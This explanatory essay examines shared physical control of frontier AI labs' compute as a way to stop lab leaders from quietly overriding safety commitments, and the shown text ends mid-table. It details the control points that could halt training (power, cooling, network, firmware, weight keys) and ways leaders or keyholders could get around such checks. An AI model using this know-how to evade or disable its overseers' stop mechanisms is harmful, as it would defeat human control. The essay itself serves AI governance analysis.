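# Sharing physical control of a frontier AI lab's computing facilities so that its leaders cannot quietly break safety commitments

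## What problem is shared control of compute meant to solve?

Shared control of compute is a proposed arrangement in which a company that builds advanced AI cannot run its own machines without someone else's consent. Compute means the chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. The proposal concerns frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Normally, a lab's leadership (the chief executive, senior managers and board) decides how the company uses its weights and compute. Under shared control, leadership would need the consent of keyholders, who might be a group of the lab's own staff, the police of the country where the data center stands,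 or an independent body. No lab has announced such a scheme, and each published proposal covers only part of one.

Shared control of compute is meant to make labs keep their safety commitments, which are promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Labs have made many of these, all voluntary. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write protocols for severe risks. Four more joined later, and twelve had published a protocol by the time of the survey.

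Suppose a lab has promised to pause training if its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Midway through a training run, the testers report that the model passes most of their tests. The chief executive and the head of safety policy, who both signed the promise, must now decide whether the model has reached the threshold. A pause would delay the lab by months while a rival carries on, and the results leave some room for doubt, since a model that passes a written test may still not be able to help an amateur make a weapon in a laboratory. If the two decide that the model has not reached the threshold, the run continues, and people outside the company may never learn that there was a decision to make.

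The scenario is invented, but the procedure is close to a real one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) made "the ultimate determination" on whether a model fell safely short of a danger threshold. They then told the board and an outside trust before going ahead. If the two could not show that the model fell short, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed the threshold, but they themselves judged whether they had shown it.

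### Why a sincere promise can fail

The leaders in the example could break their commitments even if they made them sincerely. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 economics paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the standard account of why this happens. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway, because everyone can foresee that the government will want to protect the houses once they are there. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out when the time comes.

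A pledge to pause has the same structure. The lab benefits early, through goodwill from regulators and job applications from people who worry about AI. It has to pause only later, when a model reaches the threshold, and by then it already has those benefits. Rivals and regulators who think this through will discount the pledge from the start, even if the lab means it.

The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking one's own promise or makes it harder or impossible. Jon Elster built his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) around the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Ulysses also ordered the crew to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and to ignore him until the ship had passed. This second order is the important one for a lab, because the engineers who run its data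 centers normally take orders from the people the promise is supposed to restrain, who could tell them to undo the restraint. Elster later had doubts about applying the story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that constitutions often let one group bind other people rather than itself. The same is true of labs, where a promise made by this year's board may bind a chief executive who had no part in it.

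Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to bind oneself can strengthen one's bargaining position. A buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price gets a better deal than one who only claims he won't. By the same logic, leaders who cannot restart a training run alone can truthfully say so to investors who press them to restart it.

*Constitutions and Commitment*, a 1989 article by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes the nearest historical parallel to shared control. The Stuart kings of England had forced people to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. The courts gave lenders little help because the king could dismiss judges at will. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown lost that power and needed Parliament's consent to raise money. Because the Crown had given up the power to cheat its lenders, they lent it much more, and government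 debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The arrangement seems to have worked largely because Parliament contained people whose own wealth was at stake, which gave them reason to use their veto, and because the king could not simply replace whoever refused him.

Historians dispute how quickly this worked. In a 2006 study of British borrowing, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution. If they are right, a reform can make a promise reliable decades before outsiders believe it, and a lab probably does not have that long. The comparison is also imperfect because the king's creditors could punish him by refusing to lend, while the people a dangerous model would harm have no comparable hold over the lab that trains it.

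### How one lab's promise changed

Anthropic's policy is the most useful test of whether a lab will keep a safety promise that no outsider enforces, because the company published each version and explained the changes. Anthropic was the first major lab to adopt such a policy. It described the policy as a set of if-then rules under which, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not deploy it or train stronger models until certain safeguards were in place. The rules grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.

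In the original text, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also wrote that the catastrophic risk posed by other companies' models would not make such a risk acceptable in its own. It foresaw loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

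By May 2025 Anthropic had made its safety commitments easier to get out of. It still promised that if a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed the stricter ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to a risk that existed anyway. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

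Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and of the industry-wide measures Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models able to squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

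- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

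Neither heading covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A pause pledge is hardest to keep in that situation, and arguably matters most there. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification does not oblige it to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the highest levels looked very hard for one company to achieve; Anthropic cited a study in which the research institute RAND judged the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The policy document also contains an argument about collective action, which I discuss below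 with the other arguments for flexibility.

People disagree about whether this change broke a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to labs' promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version at Anthropic, disagrees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defense, he replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if others did not follow suit. That description fits the 2025 text better than the 2023 one, which had a much narrower emergency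 clause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression of a binding pledge. He also denied that the company could revise the policy at will, since he had begun pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. However, the only constraints on the revision came from the company and its own governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so no outsider had to consent to the new wording.

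A lab can stop training without having pledged to, but its leaders can then resume whenever they choose. And leaders who would stop after a public accident might carry on after a worrying result that only they have seen.

### Quiet and open override

Leaders can override a safety commitment quietly or openly. In a quiet override, nobody outside the deciding group notices in time to object. In an open override, others cannot avoid noticing, for example because leaders have to remove a person who refuses consent.

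The quietest way to break a commitment is to find that the threshold triggering it has not been met. No rule is visibly broken, and when the evidence is ambiguous, the people doing it may not even see it as a breach. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and stronger security. Higher thresholds had requirements that might have meant stopping altogether, and for those Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, and no public evidence shows that it did, but an outsider would have had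 trouble telling.

Leaders can also change a promise shortly before it takes effect. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It logged the change and said in the later version's changelog that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Because the change was public, it was hardly a quiet override, but only a careful reader would have noticed it. Outsiders also depend on the lab to report its own lapses. They know that Anthropic once ran its evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, because Anthropic disclosed both in October 2024.

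A simple model makes the difference between the two kinds of override clearer. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, and nobody has estimated the real ones. Suppose leaders break a promise when

G > pL + K

where G is what they gain by breaking it, p is the chance that others notice, L is what they lose if others do notice (staff, customers, a friendly regulator), and K is the cost of retaking control from anyone who stands in the way. Let G be 100 and L be 200. If leadership already controls the machines, K is 0. With p at 0.3 the expected loss is 60, which is less than 100, so the leaders break the promise. With p at 0.9 it is 180, and they keep it. The balance tips at G/L, here 0.5.

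Shared control works by raising p and K. If a training run needs a keyholder's consent, the keyholder will know about the run, which raises p. Leaders who want to proceed without that consent must first dismiss the keyholder, defeat the locks or move the work elsewhere, which raises K. With K at 50, the leaders keep the promise even at p = 0.3, because 60 + 50 is more than 100. In practice, p and K would tend to rise together, because dismissing a keyholder or breaking into a data center is conspicuous. In this example, a scheme would be worth a lot even if it only turned quiet overrides into open ones.

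Publicity would not always be enough. If G were 250 and L still 200, the leaders would break the promise even if they were certain of exposure, unless K exceeded 50. When the gain is that large, publicity has to be combined with real difficulty in getting the machines back. The February rewrite may have been such a case. Anthropic made the change publicly, was criticized, and kept the new structure through three further versions by May 2026.

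The model leaves out a lot. L is smaller if every other lab is also breaking its promises. G includes the good that leaders sincerely think they will do by going ahead, which could be most of G. The model also treats keyholders as a fixed obstacle, but leaders can persuade them, pressure them or choose docile ones. Requiring three of five keyholders to agree, for example, adds little to K if all five would approve anything the leaders asked for.

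### The case for staying free to change course

Shared control that stops a reckless chief executive from breaking a promise to pause training also stops a careful one who has learned that the promise was a mistake. Promises about AI are especially likely to be mistakes because people write them years before anyone has seen the systems they govern.

In 2023, the idea at Anthropic was that a model would cross a recognizable line, and the danger would then be clear enough to justify drastic action. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models' biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections meant extra filters and tighter security, which Anthropic could manage. If it had been required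 to stop training instead, it might have paused training for most of a year over a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky expected the consequences to be worse at the next levels. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights against state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

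He also thinks rigid promises do damage before anyone invokes them. Staff work to the letter of a requirement they find unreasonable, and safety-minded people spend time on compliance when something else would reduce risk more. There is also pressure to declare models safe. His remedy was to remove the consequence, so that the company could describe its risks candidly without triggering a shutdown. I think his testimony supports at least as well keeping the consequence and having someone else judge whether the threshold has been crossed, because the pressure was so strong partly because the people making that judgment worked for the company that would face the consequence. Some pressure would remain, since the testers would presumably still work for the lab.

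Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Karnofsky goes further and denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which everyone would be better off if all held back. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a lone pause would work as an alarm. He thinks it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the politics of early 2026, and that a company that is winning is better placed to propose a draw than one that has dropped out. He allows that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can write those circumstances down in advance.

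This seems to me the strongest objection to a lab binding itself alone with a strict trigger. It has less force for a lab with a comfortable lead, which is the case where Anthropic still promises to delay, and even less if several labs bind themselves together. But a lab's leaders judge for themselves whether rivals are close and whether those rivals are careless, mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see. A promise that lapses when leaders "no longer believe" they are ahead is therefore easier to override quietly than the flat promise it replaced, however good the reasons for replacing it.

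Shared control can be more flexible than a rigid rule, however. Keyholders can agree that a promise no longer makes sense and let the run proceed, just as Ulysses' crew could untie him once they had passed the island. The leaders would then have lost some time and the power to decide alone. The need for flexibility is therefore a weaker objection to shared control when keyholders judge well and quickly, but a keyholder who refuses out of ignorance or excessive caution can harm a lab as much as a bad rule would.

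## What does physical control of a lab's compute consist of, and who has it now?

Keyholders have power over a lab only if they can withhold something the lab cannot work without, and chips suit this purpose well. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas the owner of a physical chip can keep others from using it. Frontier training is also hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

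Control of a lab's chips consists of several powers, often held by different companies. One firm may own the land and another may guard the gate, while an engineer hundreds of miles away decides which chips run which jobs. Whether a keyholder can hold the lab to its safety commitments depends on which of these powers the keyholder has.

### Seven layers of control

The table starts with the lowest layer and works up. Labs publish little about who holds their administrator accounts, firmware permissions or weight keys, so those rows describe common industry practice. The times are rough guesses.

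| Layer | Usual holder | What the holder can see or do | Speed | Selectivity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The lab's parent company, a cloud company or a landlord | End a lease or refuse to renew it; sees almost nothing | Months to years | Whole site | Poor once the tenant has moved out |
| Site access and guards | The site operator, often through a contractor | Admit or bar people; sees who and what goes in and out | Minutes, but the machines keep running | People and equipment, not workloads | Immediate |
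| Electricity and cooling | A utility outside the fence, the site operator inside it | Stop machines; sees how much power each part of the site draws | Seconds to minutes from inside | A building, a hall or a row of racks | Hours to days, with some risk to hardware |
| Network links | Telecom carriers outside, the operator or cloud company inside | Cut off users, remote staff or groups of chips; sees how much traffic flows and where | Seconds | One connection at a time | Minutes |
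| Administrator accounts and scheduling software | The lab's engineers, plus the cloud company's at a rented site | See, stop, permit and direct jobs | Seconds | A single workload | Minutes to hours, from the last saved copy |
| Chip firmware | The chip's designer, who issues it, and the administrators who install it | Make chips refuse to run without permission, if the design allows | Days for an update, perhaps seconds with a built-in switch | Chip by chip | Depends on the design |
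| Keys that decrypt model weights | The lab's security staff, sometimes through a cloud company's key service | Permit or prevent the loading of a model | Seconds, but no effect on copies already running | A single model | Good while the key exists; none once a decrypted copy has leaked |

Ownership of the land is the slowest of these powers to use. A landlord can evict a lab, but only after giving notice and perhaps suing, and the training run may be over by then. The landlord has more influence before the lab moves in, while the landlord can still write conditions into the lease.

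Guards can lock the staff out within minutes, but engineers mostly run the machines remotely and can keep doing so. Guards matter more once the machines are off, because they can stop the lab's technicians from going in to switch them back on.

An electric utility may not be able to stop a data center by itself. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which power comes from the grid or from on-site generators, and a central distributor feeds it to the racks of chips and the cooling system. If the grid fails, batteries take over, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a couple of minutes. The site might therefore keep running even if a police officer ordered the utility to cut the line. Someone inside with access to the breakers could stop it much faster. Shutting off the cooling would also work, since chips slow down and then switch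 off as they overheat, but it is riskier.

Cutting power stops harmless and dangerous workloads alike. Anthropic, for example, manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. A keyholder who cut the power to an Anthropic site to halt a training run might also cut off paying customers and the researchers who test models for danger.

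Cutting the cables to the outside world prevents customers from using the models and anyone from sending the weights elsewhere. It does not necessarily stop a training run, because the chips exchange results over a network inside the building. The run could continue even though remote engineers could no longer reach it. To stop it through the network, someone would have to disconnect the chips from one another.

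The administrator accounts give the most precise control. Scheduling software assigns chips to queued jobs, and an engineer with the right account can pause one job while the others continue. Long training runs save their progress regularly, so a pause usually loses only the work done since the last save. At a rented site, the lab's administrators choose the jobs, but the cloud company's administrators control the underlying machines and can suspend the lab's account.

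Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip before anything else. In principle, a chip's designer could write firmware that stops the chip unless it regularly receives permission to keep working. This would work no matter who owned the building. Sastry and colleagues include such remote enforcement in their list of possible policy tools.

A stored copy of a model's encrypted weights is useless without the decryption key, so a keyholder could block the release of a finished model and leave everything else running. But withholding the key does not affect a copy already in the chips' memory, and it cannot prevent the lab from training a new model from scratch.

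### Stopping is easier to share than directing

A training run needs every layer to work at once, so a keyholder who controls almost any one of them can interrupt it. Opening a breaker, for example, takes no knowledge of the lab's software. A keyholder who directed the machines would need working accounts, the lab's code and the expertise to use both, and could also copy the weights or run their own jobs. Giving a police force or an outside institute that much access would create a new security risk, and its engineers and the lab's could countermand each other's orders. A keyholder who misuses a power to stop runs can waste a lot of the lab's time and money, but does not obtain a model by doing so.

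Approval power is the power to block a workload by withholding consent it needs. In theory, it is nearly as easy to hand over. The lab could set its scheduler to refuse any large job that lacks a keyholder's digital signature. The keyholder could then block those jobs but not start them. But the engineers who maintain the scheduler could remove the check, so the keyholder also needs some say over who can change the software.

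The power to stop a run has a similar weakness. If a keyholder opens a breaker and leaves, the run stops only until a technician closes it. To keep the machines off, the keyholder must either have the guards' cooperation or hold something the technicians cannot replace.

### Holding a building tells you little about what runs in it

The research institute Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, but it warns that images can leave it unclear who owns a site and who uses it. A guard inside sees racks, cables and fans, which don't show what the machines are computing. Power use may give some hints, since a large training run tends to keep many chips busy around the clock while customer demand rises and falls over the day. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one facility can run many workloads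 in parallel or divide its machines among several users, which would blur any such pattern.

An administrator can see which jobs are running, who submitted them and how many chips each one uses. But a job labeled as a test might be a training run, and the administrator would have to read the code to find out. Neither the job information nor the code would show whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which only the people who test the model know.

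A keyholder who controls only the breaker raises K in the earlier inequality, the difficulty of retaking control, but barely changes p, the chance that others notice. They would not know when to act unless someone inside the lab reported the test results. A scheme that gives someone else control of the building therefore also needs a separate way to keep them informed.

### Who owns the labs' machines

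The largest AI developers differ widely in how much physical control they have over their compute. The usage, site and power figures below come from Epoch AI, which measures compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity. The usage figures are median estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and some are very uncertain. For example, the 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. The site counts come from a list that runs to about mid-2026 and includes sites still under construction. The power figures are for late 2026 and cover only the computing equipment.

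| Lab | Who owns most of its machines | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Listed sites | Largest operating site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 | 12 | Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle), 824 MW |
| Google DeepMind | Google, its parent | 1.58 | 17 | None among the five largest |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and others | 1.19 | 6 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon), 1,037 MW |
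| Meta | Meta | 1.00 | 6 | Prometheus, 676 MW |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | 0.62 | 1, plus 1 that it rents out | Colossus 2, Memphis, 1,246 MW |

For scale, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's November 6 chart still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, so the ranking changes quickly. About four-fifths of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and errors of that size could reorder the top of the ranking.

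OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity they use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The best available figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so it deserves some caution.

Cloud companies also sell access to the two labs' models on machines that the labs may not be able to reassign to other work. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's sales of access to OpenAI's models might use up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Cloud sales of access to Anthropic's models used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. A keyholder who could veto any job on a lab's own scheduler might have no control over these machines.

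Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use their parent companies' computers, though Meta has also signed deals to rent cloud compute, according to Epoch AI. Each parent company decides how much compute its lab gets. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google DeepMind can't use a large portion of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other purposes.

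Epoch AI reported that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its compute. SpaceX now calls the business SpaceXAI and rents computing capacity to its competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the full capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 MW, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2, alongside SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, so cutting the power there to stop one of them would stop the others too.

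Almost all the sites that Epoch AI lists as used by one of these labs are in the United States. The exception is OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati firm G42 owns the machines and Epoch AI expected the first capacity in December 2026. The list misses many smaller facilities, and *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found no good estimate of where every frontier company's compute is. It concluded that a significant proportion is probably in the US because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers there.

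A lab would also struggle to move to another country. The essay argues that moving chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can restrict without asking Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a departing lab would need to move millions.

### Why an owner and a tenant are different cases

At a company like Meta, one management controls every layer from the land to the keys that decrypt the model weights, except what the outside utility, telecom carriers and chip designers control. This makes shared control simple to arrange, since few others need to agree, but also easy to undo. No independent party shares control of the machines with the company's leaders now, so the company would have to create one. At Google DeepMind, the parent company would have to do this, because the lab's leaders cannot give away control of Google's data centers.

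A lab that rents its compute already shares control with its cloud suppliers. They hold the buildings, the breakers and the underlying machines, and the lab cannot hand any of these to a keyholder without their consent. It can hand over control of the software it runs on top. Anthropic, for example, built its own software layer to distribute workloads across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. An approval rule in such software could cover several suppliers' sites at once, but the software would presumably also make it easier to move a job away from any single site that a keyholder had stopped.

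Contracts make pausing expensive for a tenant. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* reported, based on a confidential version of the prospectus, that about 80% of Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending either cannot be canceled or must be paid whether or not it uses the capacity. If its spending with Google falls short of its commitment, it must pay the difference. During a pause, Anthropic would owe most of the rent while earning less, which adds to G, the gain from breaking a promise. An owner that has already paid for its chips faces a similar loss when they sit idle, but doesn't owe the money to a competitor.

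Anthropic's suppliers also have some power over it. It warned investors that its business could suffer if they curtailed, repriced or ended its access to compute, and that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both invest in it and compete with it, might not match its own. Either side can cancel its agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Cancelling would take too long to stop a dangerous run, but the threat could still put heavy pressure on a lab. It is unclear whether cloud providers would make good keyholders, since these terms don't require them to care about a lab's safety commitments.

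Who owns and who rents these facilities is also changing. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reported that Anthropic planned to lease its own data centers as well as rent cloud compute. Six months later, Anthropic announced a venture called Theseus Infrastructure. Funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC will own it, and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, according to Macquarie (2026). Under Anthropic's wider strategy, partners supply the land and power and run the buildings day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

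If Anthropic's engineers then run the machines directly, no cloud company's administrators will be able to suspend its account at those sites. Its leaders would have more control to share with a keyholder, but fewer outsiders could stop them if they chose not to share it. The landlord would still control the building and probably the circuit breakers.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A lab that wants to rent compute elsewhere therefore has few options.

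### An example lab

An invented lab, Tarn, combines the two cases. It has compute equal to one million H100 chips, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and it uses three sites:

- **Site A** holds 60% of the compute, or 600,000 H100e. Tarn owns the land, the building and the chips, and its own staff run everything. The site is in Tarn's home country.
- **Site B** holds 20%, or 200,000 H100e. Tarn rents it from a cloud company in the same country.
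- **Site C** holds another 20%. Tarn rents it from a different cloud company, in a second country.

At sites B and C, the cloud companies control the buildings, the circuit breakers and the underlying machines. Tarn's engineers use one scheduler to choose which jobs run at all three sites, and its security staff hold the keys to the model weights.

Suppose Tarn is training a new model on 500,000 H100e at site A, a run that should take 100 days. Tarn uses the site's other 100,000 H100e, and everything at sites B and C, to serve customers. On day 40, a keyholder who controls only site A cuts the power there. This stops the training run and a fifth of the computing that serves Tarn's customers.

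If Tarn has copies of its data and the partly trained model elsewhere, its leaders can restart the run on the rented machines. The remaining 60 days of work would take 75 days on B and C together, or 150 days on one of them. These figures are optimistic because they ignore the slow links between distant sites. To use both sites, Tarn would have to stop serving its customers, which everyone would notice. If it used only one, it could keep 40% of its original customer service running on the other and blame the reduction on an outage. A keyholder with a veto over the scheduler could block the restart at either site, if Tarn's engineers could not remove the veto.

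## How can control be divided so that no group can act alone?

Giving control to a single keyholder would mostly move the problem to that person, whom Tarn's leaders could persuade or replace. If Tarn divides the power among several people or institutions, anyone who wants to misuse it needs accomplices. How much this helps depends on how many keyholders must agree and how easily the same influence could sway them all. Tarn first has to decide what happens when keyholders do nothing.

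### When keyholders are absent or deadlocked

Under approval power, a job that needs the keyholders' signatures does not start if they are away or cannot agree, but a job they have already signed continues. Leaders therefore have a reason to ask for approval early, before worrying test results come in, and to describe the job as broadly as they can.

Stop power is the power to halt a workload that is already running. Inaction favors the leaders, because the run continues if the keyholders are asleep or deadlocked when a bad result arrives. Leaders who wanted to weaken this kind of control could leave keyholder seats vacant.

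Permission can also lapse unless keyholders renew it. Tarn's training run might get permission for seven days at a time, after which the scheduler would save its progress and pause it. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. Leaders cannot keep the run going by stalling the keyholders or leaving them uninformed, because it needs their approval every week. But a flu outbreak or a broken network link can stop a harmless run. And if a danger appears the day after a renewal, the run still has permission for six more days, so a lab would probably want an emergency stop as well.

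*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such a system could keep working through a deadlock. In its proposal, governments jointly set rules that AI chips enforce. All the governments must sign each new set of rules, which expires after, for example, three months. If they cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the existing rules, so one government cannot shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. A lab could similarly require four of five keyholders to approve a new run, but only three to let it continue on unchanged terms.

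Aarne and Petrie also found that after the signatories agree on stricter rules, a few of them could cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old rules and continuing to use those in some data centers. One of their remedies is a signing device that numbers everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting permissions. A lab could get some of the same protection by sending every signature to all the keyholders.

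### Splitting a key

Under threshold approval, an action needs the agreement of any k of n keyholders, so n − k + 1 refusals block it. With five keyholders, blocking takes three refusals if three approvals are required, two if four are required, and one if all five are required, which gives every keyholder a veto.

Whether requiring unanimity makes a system cautious depends on what the vote is for. Aarne and Petrie point out that in their scheme, where governments must agree unanimously to tighten the rules, the most risk-tolerant government sets the level of risk for everyone. If a lab needs unanimity to run a job, the most cautious keyholder sets that level. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, considers both a shutdown that any one overseer can order and a shutdown that requires all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's n-of-m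 disabling mechanism is an intermediate option, which requires a set number of the keyholders to agree.

A lab can implement threshold approval by giving each keyholder a separate digital signature and having software count the signatures. It can also split one key into pieces. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to do this so that any k pieces rebuild the key and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

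Suppose there are five keyholders, and any three of them can rebuild the key. The key is the number 11. In all the arithmetic, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 17, as on a clock with 17 hours.

1. Because three people must agree, choose a formula with three terms whose first term is the key: q(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x². The 3 and the 5 are random, and the person setting up the scheme destroys them afterwards.
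2. Give the first keyholder q(1), the second q(2) and so on. For the first, 11 + 3 + 5 = 19, which leaves 2. The five pieces are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.
3. To recover the key, any three keyholders find the one formula of this type that fits their pieces. For the first three, the calculation shortens to 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which is 6 − 9 + 14 = 11.

If only the first two keyholders conspire, they can work out that the key is q(3) − 3. But q(3) could be any of the 17 possible values, so the key could be too, and they know no more about it than someone with no share. A real key would have dozens of digits, and a different threshold would need a formula with a different number of terms, but the method is the same.

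*How to Share a Secret* also covers changes of keyholder. The group can add a piece for a newcomer without changing anyone else's. It can also replace all the pieces without changing the key, by choosing a new random formula with the same first term. Someone who steals one piece before the replacement and another after it can't combine them. Removing a keyholder is harder, because it only works if the person destroys their piece. Three dismissed keyholders who had kept pieces from the same batch could still rebuild the key, so the lab would have to change the key itself to shut them out.

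A worse weakness of secret sharing for a lab is that keyholders can't easily take back their consent. If three keyholders combine their pieces to decrypt a model's weights, whoever runs the calculation has the complete key and might keep a copy. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to a one-time release or a backup. Separate signatures work better for everyday approvals, since each can cover a single job for a limited time. Cryptographers have also built threshold signatures, which let a group sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

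None of these methods determines who should hold the keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents through signed compute licenses, points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. It lists a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent as candidates, and treats the choice as an assumption on which the whole design depends.

### How many keyholders should have to agree?

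A high threshold makes improper approval less likely and wrongful refusal more likely. To see how much, suppose five keyholders decide independently. Each one gives in to an improper request with probability 0.2 and approves a proper request with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least k of the five say yes is

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5,

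where p is the chance that one keyholder says yes and C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of five. For an improper request at 4 of 5, there are five ways for exactly four to give in and one way for all five to. The sum is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067, or 0.67%.

The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that some shared pressure makes every keyholder yield at once.

| Rule | Improper request approved | Proper request refused | Improper request approved, with shared pressure |
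|---|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.86% | 15.2% |
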